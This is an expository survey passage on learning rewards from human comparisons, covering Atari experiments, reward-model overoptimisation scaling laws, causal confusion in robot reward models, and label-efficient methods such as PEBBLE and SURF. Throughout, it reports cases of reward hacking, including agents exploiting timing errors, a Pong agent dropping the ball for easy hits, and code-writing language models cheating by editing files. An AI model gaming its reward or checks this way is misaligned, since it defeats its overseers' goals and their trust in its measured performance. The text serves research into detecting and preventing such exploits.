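The learned reward did better than the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. In four other games it reached between 60% and 80% of the true-reward score, and in Breakout, Hero and Seaquest it reached a third or less. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because their agents had feedback on less than 1% of their experience while DQfD received the score at every step. Given that difference, most of these results are respectable, but the Seaquest result is still a failure.

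Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, which perfect imitation could not have produced. Superhuman here means better than the game tester, who lost at Pong by an average of eight points and never did better than a draw. The agent also seems to have surpassed the tester in Breakout, averaging 85 against the tester's best of 79, although its scores varied widely between runs. In the other six games the tester remained far ahead. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can take an agent past a weak demonstrator, but they include no case of an agent surpassing a strong one.

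One reason for the gap to the true reward is that comparisons convey the size of rewards poorly. Suppose three events in a game are worth 10, 11 and 100 points. An oracle prefers the 11 to the 10 and the 100 to the 10, and both answers produce the same label, so the reward model can't learn from them that the second difference is 90 times as large. To learn this, it needs comparisons with something in between. For example, if a clip with five 10-point events loses to a clip with one 100-point event, the large reward must be worth more than five small ones. The program chose clips at random, so such informative pairs turned up only by chance. An annotator's errors can also reveal the size of a difference, but the oracle made none.

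In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, earns small rewards for shooting enemies, and earns a much larger one for collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface. The reward model did not capture this difference in size, and the agent never learned to surface. The experimental design was also at fault, because the researchers had replaced the signal that a game was over with a small penalty, which the agent could more than make up by staying underwater and shooting for longer.

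Ibarz and colleagues checked the reward models by plotting the learned reward against the true reward, summed over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the learned reward were perfect, the points would lie on a straight line. With oracle labels, the match was reasonably good in most games and better over the longer stretches, so the model often predicted roughly how much reward had occurred but not exactly when. Agents can exploit such timing errors, and did so in three games when the researchers trained them on a frozen reward model.

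A poor fit to the labels can also be harmless. In Enduro the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, on its face the worst result of the nine games. The Enduro score rises continuously with the car's speed, so two almost identical clips often differ by a single point, and the oracle still labels one of them better. The reward model failed to predict the labels for these near-ties, but it learned to penalise crashes, which was enough for the agent to drive well.

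### Why human labels did worse than synthetic ones

Contractors labelled clips for agents that had demonstrations, in two runs per game, one with 6,800 labels and one with 3,400. As in 2017, their instructions were to judge only what the clips showed. Their labels gave similar results to the oracle's in most games, clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better results only in BeamRider.

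Some of the damage came from the contractors mislabelling between 5% and 10% of the pairs. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers had the oracle make random mistakes at various rates. Error rates like the contractors' had little effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. This may be because points are scarce in that game, so few pairs carry any information and a handful of wrong answers can outweigh the right ones.

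In Pong and Breakout, the contractors' priorities, rather than their mistakes, explain the results. They valued hitting the ball above scoring points, which is understandable because in a 1.7-second clip the agent may well hit the ball but seldom wins a point. The reward model learned to give high reward for hits, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. The game's own score does not punish death, and progress requires taking risks.

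The contractors also tried to encourage exploration. Their labels favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. Ibarz and colleagues had thought that this might give human labels an advantage in games that are hard to explore, much as human labels had helped the 2017 agent learn to overtake in Enduro. Instead it created what they call "reward pits", in which the agent kept repeating some fruitless behaviour. If the reward model gives a reward for moving in the right direction, the agent can collect that reward repeatedly without ever arriving. The designer of a hand-written reward can prevent this by subtracting as much for each step back as the step forward earned, but an annotator who sees one pair of clips at a time has no practical way to balance rewards like this.

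These failures are more worrying than random errors because more labels would not remove them. The contractors were consistent, and the reward model learned their idea of good play, which differed from the game's score. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. Someone who wanted an agent that avoids dying in Montezuma's Revenge would have got one, but nobody would want an agent that drops the ball in Pong.

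Human labels had clearly failed on Q\*bert in 2017, but they worked better in the 2018 experiments. Over 25 steps, the reward model trained on human labels could not distinguish finer differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but over 1,000 steps its totals matched the true reward well. This supports Christiano and colleagues' suspicion that people struggle to read short clips of the game, but it also suggests the lost detail matters little once the agent has demonstrations to learn from.

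Human labels also arrived more slowly. The oracle labelled clips after every round, whereas the contractors labelled them about every six hours, or roughly every 12 rounds (1.2 million agent steps). This delay may explain part of the gap between human and synthetic labels, but Ibarz and colleagues did not measure its effect separately.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking which of two attempts is better overall forces people to merge several standards into one answer. When a robot serves toast, for example, one attempt may use the spatula but drop the toast, while another delivers it unhygienically with the gripper's fingers. Their annotators named qualities themselves, such as speed or care, and compared full trajectories on each one separately. The method started from demonstrations of mixed quality, and its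 policies beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points on four tasks with a real robot. In Pong, separate answers for "hit the ball" and "won the point" would at least have shown the researchers what the contractors were prioritising.

### Ideas that did not help

Like choosing pairs by disagreement, several other ideas that Ibarz and colleagues tried in 2018 failed or helped little. They could not keep training stable with distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of the average. Sharing weights between the policy and the reward model also destabilised training, even though both networks have to learn to process the same screen images. Using image features from a network trained on photographs slightly reduced the number of labels needed in some games. Asking for comparisons between two clips of the expert had no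 effect.

They had higher hopes for semi-supervised training, which also learns from unlabelled data. The agent produces millions of unlabelled observations, so using them might save a lot of human time. The technique they tried had worked well in image recognition, but here it barely reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable. They suggest that such methods may be poorly suited to learning rewards, because two nearly identical screens can have quite different rewards.

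That result no longer looks final. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot arm learned to lift a banana and open a drawer from 50 demonstrations per task, half of them unsuccessful, and only 5 or 10 human comparisons. A program predicted the answers for another 2,000 or 3,000 pairs. The robot succeeded more often than one trained on the human labels alone. This shows that unlabelled clips can help, but the tasks were short and simple and the robot had only ten attempts at each, so it doesn't show that they would have helped in Atari.

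In 2018, the researchers accidentally covered the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own observations. This mismatch reduced the agent's score to zero in the games where it relied most on demonstrations. Adding noise and other safeguards to make the agent more robust only lowered its performance. An agent that learns by imitation may therefore depend on details of the recording that a person would not notice.

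### Later ways of combining the two

The 2018 protocol used demonstrations mainly to train the policy. The reward model saw them only in the automatic labels, which compared the expert with the agent's earliest behaviour. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, extended this idea to the whole of training. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, treats each demonstration as better than everything the agent has done so far. Leaving out a constant for the teacher's reliability, and any ranking among the demonstrations themselves, the assumed probability of choosing a demonstration is

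P(demonstration) = exp(R_D) / (exp(R_D) + Σ exp(R_k))

where R_D is the demonstration's total learned reward and the sum runs over the agent's trajectories. With a single agent trajectory, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. The reward model trains on these rankings and on ordinary comparisons of clips at the same time.

On the simulated robot Half-Cheetah, LEOPARD reached a true reward of 5,650. The best version of a two-stage method, which learned a reward from demonstrations and then adjusted it with comparisons, reached 1,540. On Ant, the figures were 2,630 and −766. These are averages over 16 runs each, far more than in 2018. But the two-stage method differs from the 2018 protocol, which kept the demonstrations in the policy's training data throughout. The demonstrations also came from agents trained on the true reward, so LEOPARD could fairly safely assume that they were better than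 the learner's behaviour. With an expert like the one in Enduro, that assumption would be false, and LEOPARD would keep training the reward model on it.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) used demonstrations differently in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When a person chooses between two clips, the choice does not show which moment decided it. Their method measures how far each step of a clip is from the most similar step in a demonstration, and gives closer steps more weight in the clip's total reward. With one demonstration and 200 human labels, a simulated robot arm succeeded in 56% of attempts at closing a box and 70% at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 40% for the better of two rival methods.

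They also tested a recipe modelled on the 2018 work, imitation followed by comparisons, and found almost no benefit from the imitation stage. With 100 labels, imitation lowered the success rate on five of eight tasks, raised it on two and made no difference on one. But their agents had only one demonstration to imitate, and they learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour instead of exploring. In 2018, demonstrations helped mainly by taking the agent to places it would not have found, and that benefit disappears when the data already include those places.

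Physical robots now learn mostly from demonstrations at first, and comparisons then refine the result. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used two hours of demonstrations per task to adapt Gemini Robotics On-Device, a robot control model from Google DeepMind, to a humanoid robot. A person then compared 100 pairs of full attempts. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposed 12 sequences of step-by-step rewards for each attempt, and a program kept the sequences that agreed best with the person's choices. The researchers trained a reward model on these sequences. After two rounds of practice and retraining, the success rate rose from 93% to 100% at packing a box, from 70% to 98% at inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53% to 96% at passing a plate from one hand to the other.

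A hundred comparisons is far fewer than the 6,800 used for one Atari game, but the models had learned a great deal before the first comparison. When Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to π0.5, an openly available robot model, it reached only 76%, 56% and 30%. The robot also needed far less practice than an Atari agent, with 100 attempts per task in each round, so it had fewer chances to find errors in a reward model that received no new labels.

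## What happens when the feedback stops: agents that exploit the reward model

When a policy trains against a reward model that gets no new labels, its behaviour usually improves at first and then often gets worse, even though the predicted reward keeps rising. Coste, Anwar and colleagues call this overoptimisation in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Christiano and colleagues saw a related failure in Pong in 2017. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues produced overoptimisation on purpose by freezing reward models that had worked well.

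### Pong with early labels only

In the 2017 test, an oracle gave all its labels at the start of training, when the policy acted more or less at random. Christiano and colleagues used 5,000 labels per Atari game, close to the 5,500 of a normal run, so the number of labels explains little of the difference in results between the two. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

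Christiano and colleagues attribute this to a change in the situations the agent encountered. A paddle that moves at random often misses the ball and seldom gets it past the opponent, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones. From these, a reward model can learn that losing a point is bad, but that is only part of the goal, and an endless rally satisfies it. In a normal run, a policy that has learned to return the ball also wins some points, the annotator prefers those clips, and the reward model learns that winning points is good.

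### Frozen reward models in Atari

The reward model in the Pong test had no labels on competent play. Ibarz and colleagues tested reward models without that weakness. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from the best run with the full 6,800 oracle labels, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though having a finished reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed.

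Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing in the learned rewards. Suppose a game awards points for opening a door, and the reward model gives its reward slightly early, as the character reaches the door. Over a long stretch of ordinary play, the learned and true reward totals match. But an agent can repeatedly walk up to the door and back away, collecting the learned reward each time without opening it.

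These reward models had already guided one agent to a good score. That agent probably found errors in them too, but the oracle then labelled clips of the resulting behaviour, and those labels corrected the reward model. This fixed only the errors that the first agent found, and a second agent can find others.

### Why training finds the errors

Labels constrain the reward model only in situations like those in the clips. Elsewhere the model extrapolates, and its predictions are too high in some situations and too low in others. The policy learns to avoid situations where the predicted reward is too low, which does little harm unless the best behaviour lies there. Training also makes the policy more likely to take actions that lead to situations where the predicted reward is too high.

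This selection matters even when the errors are random. Suppose an agent could behave in 1,000 equally good ways, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the reward model overrates its top-scoring behaviour by about 3.2. Testing the reward model on randomly chosen behaviour would show typical errors of only about 1.

Random errors alone would make the agent disappointing, but they would not make it worse as training goes on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. When the learned reward rises, the true reward rises on average by this fraction of the increase:

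Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so Gao and colleagues conclude that any fall in the true reward under further optimisation needs another explanation. They attribute most of it to behaviour outside the range that the labels covered. For example, if longer answers are always better among the labelled examples, a reward model that learns this pattern will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

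### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this kind of error in simulated robots, under conditions much more favourable than those in Atari. A program compared 52,326 pairs of whole trajectories without mistakes, and the reward model's input contained all the information needed to calculate the true reward. The robots had to touch a target with the tip of an arm (Reacher), feed a person with a spoon (Feeding), or scratch an itch on a person's arm (Itch Scratching).

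| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failed policy received a higher total learned reward than the successful one, so the reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the failures. In Reacher, the totals were 45.0 for the failed policy and 3.4 for the successful one.

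In Feeding, nearly all the labelled trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but the signed difference becomes negative behind the head, so the robot could get more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth than by feeding the person. In Reacher, high joint speeds coincided with high reward slightly more often than chance, and the trained arm folded up and spun faster than in any labelled trajectory.

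Removing inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal in Reacher. It did not help in Feeding, where the reward model needed the misleading input. In Itch Scratching, neither more labels nor a larger network was enough. The robot improved drastically only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether it had just performed a proper scratch, which requires contact, movement and limited force. This fix may not work in richer tasks, where nobody can supply such an input for everything that matters.

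Accuracy on new comparisons predicted these failures poorly. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on fewer labels. The new comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data, which did not include the behaviour that the policy would later discover.

### How new labels repair the reward model

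Online feedback can correct an exploit after the policy finds it. Clips of the new behaviour enter the pool from which the program draws pairs. The annotator prefers other clips, the reward model lowers its output for the behaviour, and the policy no longer gains from it. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs designed to make it fail.

The exploit is corrected only once it is fairly common, because the program draws clips at random. Under the full labelling schedule in 2018, a round of 100,000 agent steps produced about 50 comparisons at the start of a run, but only about five at the end. Late in training, an exploit that takes up 1% of the agent's play appears in about one comparison every ten rounds, or a million steps. If it takes up half of the play, it appears in three or four comparisons every round. Human annotators can add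 a further delay. The 2018 contractors labelled clips only about every 12 rounds.

In a simulator, this delay only wastes training time, but a robot in a kitchen would carry out the bad behaviour repeatedly before anyone corrected it.

Fixing an exploit also requires the annotator to recognise it. An oracle always recognises an exploit that lowers the score within the clip. The Pong rally is harder to correct because every clip of it shows competent play in which neither side scores, so comparing two of them produces a tie. The annotator can express a preference for scoring only if some other clip shows a won point.

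### Did online feedback prevent reward hacking?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. They took this to suggest that online human feedback "is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games". Their comparison supports part of this claim. In the three games where the hacking occurred, the frozen reward models came from the best runs, so if anything the comparison favoured freezing.

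Online labels did not fully prevent exploits, however. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the true score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. Online feedback corrected exploits after they had appeared, so a run that ended during one of these drops would have left a bad policy.

The claim also involves a human in the loop, but the frozen reward models came from runs that used oracle labels. Results from the runs with contractors were less favourable. In Pong, the agent that dropped the ball to get an easy hit had online feedback throughout. Ibarz and colleagues treat this as a difference between the contractors' goal and the game's score, separate from reward hacking. A later section discusses exploits that deceive the annotator.

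Online labels also failed in a test where a program labelled every comparison correctly. Tien and colleagues repeated a cycle 50 times in which they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, had the program compare them with each other and with the old ones, and trained the reward model and policy further. The reward model still predicted new comparisons very well, but the policy performed poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration and do not establish why it failed. The 2018 claim therefore holds in a narrow sense, since no exploit lasted in nine Atari games with oracle labels, but this does not show that online labels will remove exploits from other tasks.

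### Laws of overoptimisation in language models

Four years after the Atari experiments, Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as a policy exploits a frozen reward model. They used language models from the GPT-3 series. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the larger model.

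They then optimised answers against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far either method had changed the answers, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the original one and grows as the two diverge. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R, measured from its starting level, followed

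- best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

The coefficient α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation undoes the gain. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000 this is 5.9, so d is about 2.4. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for illustration, the true reward peaks at 1.0 when the reward model picks from about 150 answers. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, even though the learned reward of the chosen answer keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000.

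One test question was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a learned reward of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and the learned reward rose to 0.90 while the true reward fell to −0.34. Individual questions do not follow the formula closely. For this one, the best of 30,000 answers, about a pothole, had a slightly higher true reward than "A sponge".

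Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, which is encouraging for larger policies, though this is evidence from only two sizes. Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws might fail for policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

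Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. They found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic fit to the KL divergence.

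### Repeated rounds of feedback

The same formula gives a prediction for online feedback. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels at each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final true reward increases by

β · d · ln k

Four rounds would add 1.39 · β · d. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69 · β · d, so each extra round helps less than the one before. The formula cannot hold for every number of rounds, and Gao and colleagues expected it to break down when the stages become very short. The 500 rounds of the 2018 Atari runs may lie beyond that point.

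Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds directly. They trained small language models for four rounds, again with a larger reward model as the annotator, which compared the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design they tried.

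Training each reward model on all the labels so far, as Ibarz and colleagues had done, worked best. Using only the latest round's labels worked less well, which is some evidence against the 2017 choice to keep only the latest 3,000 labels.

Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the policy from its original state in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round could not always recover from an earlier exploit, even with a better reward model, partly because their behaviour had become less varied. The 2018 Atari agents also continued from their latest policy, but their drops were temporary. It may have helped that they kept taking some random actions, and that those with demonstrations kept imitating the expert.

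A single large repair can also fail. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter language model as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. The policy's score on a separate benchmark of counselling quality reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while its score from the reward model kept rising. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

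The researchers then added about 15,000 comparisons in which a good reply without any known exploit beat a reply that contained one, and retrained the reward model. A policy trained on the new reward model also improved and then got worse, and most of its exploits were new. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%.

### Planners that exploit an accurate reward model

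An agent can exploit a reward model without training on it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied robots that choose their actions by search, guided by a learned reward. The planner generated 256 noisy variations of the next 20 actions that an imitation policy would take. The reward model scored each plan, and the robot executed the first action of a weighted average of the plans before planning again. A harder search put more of the weight on the highest-scoring plans. The planner predicted the results of its actions with the true simulator, so errors in a learned model of the physics could not cause the robot's failures.

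In one task, a simulated arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips, could not tell which clip was better in 55 of them, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. A reward model trained on these labels predicted 97% of held-out answers. Using the learned reward, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search, but never with hard search, when it pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Hard search on the true reward succeeded every time, as did the imitation policy without any planning.

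When a program ordered all 300 pairs by their true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well without 55 randomly chosen pairs, but failed every time without the 55 pairs that the person could not decide, even though the remaining answers were all correct. A planner chooses between plans that differ only slightly, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hardest.

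As in Tien and colleagues' experiments, the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem. A reward model trained on 500 labels from a program correctly predicted 88% of held-out answers, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans correlated only 0.07 with the true reward.

Labels on the planner's own behaviour helped more than any other remedy. Bakshi and Bose spent half of a 500-label budget on clips from the planner, and the true reward on the drawer task rose from 504 to 834. This result supports the idea of online feedback, even though the planner's clips came from only one extra round.

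### Other remedies and how well they work

A common remedy is to train several reward models and distrust behaviour on which they disagree. The 2017 agents used the average of three models, which offers little protection if one model's estimate is far too high. A pessimistic ensemble subtracts a measure of disagreement from the average. But models trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement could understate the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

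Another approach is to limit the search. Bakshi and Bose proved that the true gain from searching is at least

predicted gain − σ · s

where σ is the spread of the reward model's errors over the candidate plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights them. If all plans have equal weight, s is 0. If the planner picks the best of 256, s is about 16. When the scores are normally distributed, the best of 256 lies about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. A gain is then certain only if the errors have less than about 18% of the spread of the scores. With a suitable milder weighting, the planner can guarantee some gain whenever the errors have a smaller spread than the scores.

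To estimate σ, they had an oracle rank 100 pairs of the planner's plans and counted how often the reward model's rankings matched. The table compares this calibrated search with a pessimistic ensemble. Plate-slide is a second task for the simulated arm, and Half-Cheetah is the running robot from the 2017 experiments, here with labels from crowd workers. The figures are true rewards, with the share of successful runs in brackets.

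| Method | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate-slide, 500 program labels | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) | 412 |
| Hard search on the true reward | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) | 980 |
| Hard search on one reward model | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) | 262 |
| Hard search on a pessimistic ensemble | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) | 295 |
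| Calibrated search | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) | 357 |

The ensemble helped a lot in one case and hardly at all in the others. Calibrated search avoided the worst failures but did not beat the imitation policy in any of these four cases. With the human labels, it did not search at all because the reward model appeared too unreliable. Calibrated search is a good way to avoid harm, but the robot would have done better here without the reward model.

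Pessimism also has a drawback while labels are still available, because uncertain behaviour is often what most needs a label. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a planner that seeks out uncertain behaviour until the label budget runs out. Bakshi and Bose tried a similar planner on a reward model that received no new labels. The planner opened the drawer in 2 of 10 runs with the program's labels and never completed the plate-slide task, though it also failed without the preference for uncertainty.

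Penalising agents for moving away from the labelled data has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the policy's reward in proportion to its KL divergence from the starting policy. At any distance from the starting policy, the true reward was the same as without the penalty, so the effect was much like stopping training early. Tien and colleagues trained a separate network to detect behaviour unlike the labelled trajectories and penalised the robot for it. Performance got even worse, because the robot could exploit errors in the detector as well.

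Penalties for specific exploits have worked better, provided that the exploits can be detected. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for language models that write code, cheating requires changing a file, so a simple program can catch it. When training included a fixed penalty for cheating, true performance recovered and kept improving.

Baldo and colleagues penalised exploits that nobody had listed in advance. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's responses and could propose one new penalty, while a second model checked every response for the penalised behaviours. Late in training, the counselling score averaged 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without. In a creative writing task, the scores were 60.8 with penalties and 56.0 without. The model that proposed penalties needed examples from at least two different prompts, so this method, like online labels,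 can correct an exploit only after it has appeared. For example, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties until that opening was penalised.

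## PEBBLE and later methods that need fewer labels

The robots in the 2017 experiments learned from about 700 comparisons each, but a quarter of those comparisons showed an untrained policy, and the training algorithm discarded each batch of experience after learning from it. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tried to remove both kinds of waste without using demonstrations, which Ibarz and colleagues had used to save labels in 2018.

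### How PEBBLE works

PEBBLE begins with a period of exploration and then repeats three steps until training ends:

1. A teacher compares a batch of clip pairs, and the program fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
2. The program recalculates the reward of every step in the agent's memory with the new reward model.
3. The policy acts in the environment, adds its new experience to the memory, and trains on random samples from the whole memory.

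The exploration takes 10,000 steps and needs no labels. During this time the agent's reward is

r = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

where the neighbours are all the states in the agent's memory, and a state describes the robot's position and movement. A state far from everything the agent has already seen earns a high reward. The formula comes from a way of estimating entropy, which measures how evenly the agent's visits spread over the possible states. Apart from constants, the estimate is the average of these log distances, so an agent that maximises the reward spreads its visits out.

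Because the agent explores first, the first clips show a range of movements, and the teacher's first answers are more informative than answers about random behaviour would be. Once the reward model has scored this early experience, the agent can learn from it too.

For the third step, Lee and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, meaning it can learn from experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. The 2017 algorithms were on-policy and needed fresh experience for every update. An agent that learns from less experience also needs fewer labels, because it reaches good behaviour sooner and more of the remaining comparisons can cover the finer points of the task.

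Christiano and colleagues had avoided off-policy learning because the reward changes during training. A memory filled over many rounds would contain rewards from many versions of the reward model, so the policy would learn from inconsistent rewards. Recalculating all the stored rewards solves this problem. It also lets a single comparison of two clips change the reward of every similar step in memory. Ibarz and colleagues had already recalculated old rewards in a similar way in 2018.

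### Label budgets and results

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running robots and on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. A program they call a scripted teacher compared the clips in place of a person.

| Tasks | Label budgets | Clip length |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | 400 to 1,400 | 50 steps |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 | 10 steps |
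| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 to 50,000 | 10 steps |

With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE trained walking robots to do as well as robots that SAC trained on the true reward. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with 2,100 labels, the rebuilt method did not match PPO trained on the true reward. On the arm tasks, PEBBLE again matched SAC and beat the rebuilt method.

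In tests on Quadruped, recalculating the stored rewards improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration period improved it further. Exploration also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on two of the three walking robots, so its benefit does not depend on off-policy learning.

The label budgets for the arm were still large. The largest budget for sweeping a puck into a hole, a fairly simple task, was 50,000 comparisons, about seven times what an Atari agent received in 2018. At the three to five seconds per answer that contractors took in 2017, that many comparisons would take one person 40 to 70 hours.

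In a smaller set of trials, people taught the robots by comparing one-second clips, and no behaviour took more than an hour of human time. A cart learned to swing a pole from 50 comparisons, and Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200. Hopper learned a backflip from 50, compared with 900 for the 2017 backflip. In another trial, Walker was trained on the benchmark's own reward and got the maximum score while walking on one leg, an example of reward hacking. Walker learned to use both legs from 200 human comparisons.

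The authors served as the trainers in these trials and knew what the algorithm needed. Their evidence of success is a set of videos. The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 is too large to dismiss, but the two teams did not judge their backflips by the same standard.

### Getting more out of each answer

SURF, which Park, Seo and colleagues published in 2022, adds two ways of getting more training data from a small set of labels. First, when the reward model predicts the answer to an unlabelled pair of clips with very high confidence, such as 99%, the program uses that prediction as a training label. Second, it cuts a shorter segment from each clip in a labelled pair and keeps the person's answer. This produces many slightly different examples from one comparison, although the answer may be wrong if the cut removes the moment that decided it.

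With the first technique, a reward model trained on very few labels can be confidently wrong and then grow more confident by training on its own mistakes. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, tested several methods with few labels on six simulated tasks and measured each score as a fraction of what SAC achieved with the true reward. SURF averaged 0.43 while plain PEBBLE averaged 0.53, which is consistent with this risk.

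*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* replaces the reward model's guesses with a measure of visual similarity. A network trained on videos of everyday human activities converts each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips lie close together. The program then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones at the lowest total distance, a calculation called optimal transport. Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and C and D are an unlabelled pair. The score for C over D is

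m(A, C) · m(B, D) − m(A, D) · m(B, C)

where m is the strength of the match between two clips. The score is positive if C resembles the winner and D the loser more than the other way round. The program adds up these scores over all labelled pairs, predicts an answer from the total, and drops predictions whose totals are too close to zero.

With only ten labels per task, the predicted answers were right more than 90% of the time on six of seven tasks, and 67% of the time on the seventh, Sweep Into. The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. On four recordings of walking and hopping robots, they averaged 92.8 points, compared with 65.3 for agents that used the ten labels alone and 93.6 for agents trained on the true reward. On four arm tasks, they succeeded 67.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the ten labels alone and 71.0% for the true reward. SURF did better than the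 ten labels alone on the arm tasks (51.0%) but worse on the walking and hopping robots (59.5 points).

Another way to save labels is to teach the reward network how actions change the environment's state before fitting the rewards. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained the network to represent these changes using unlabelled experience, then fitted the rewards using that representation. They report that this made learning from comparisons about ten times as efficient.

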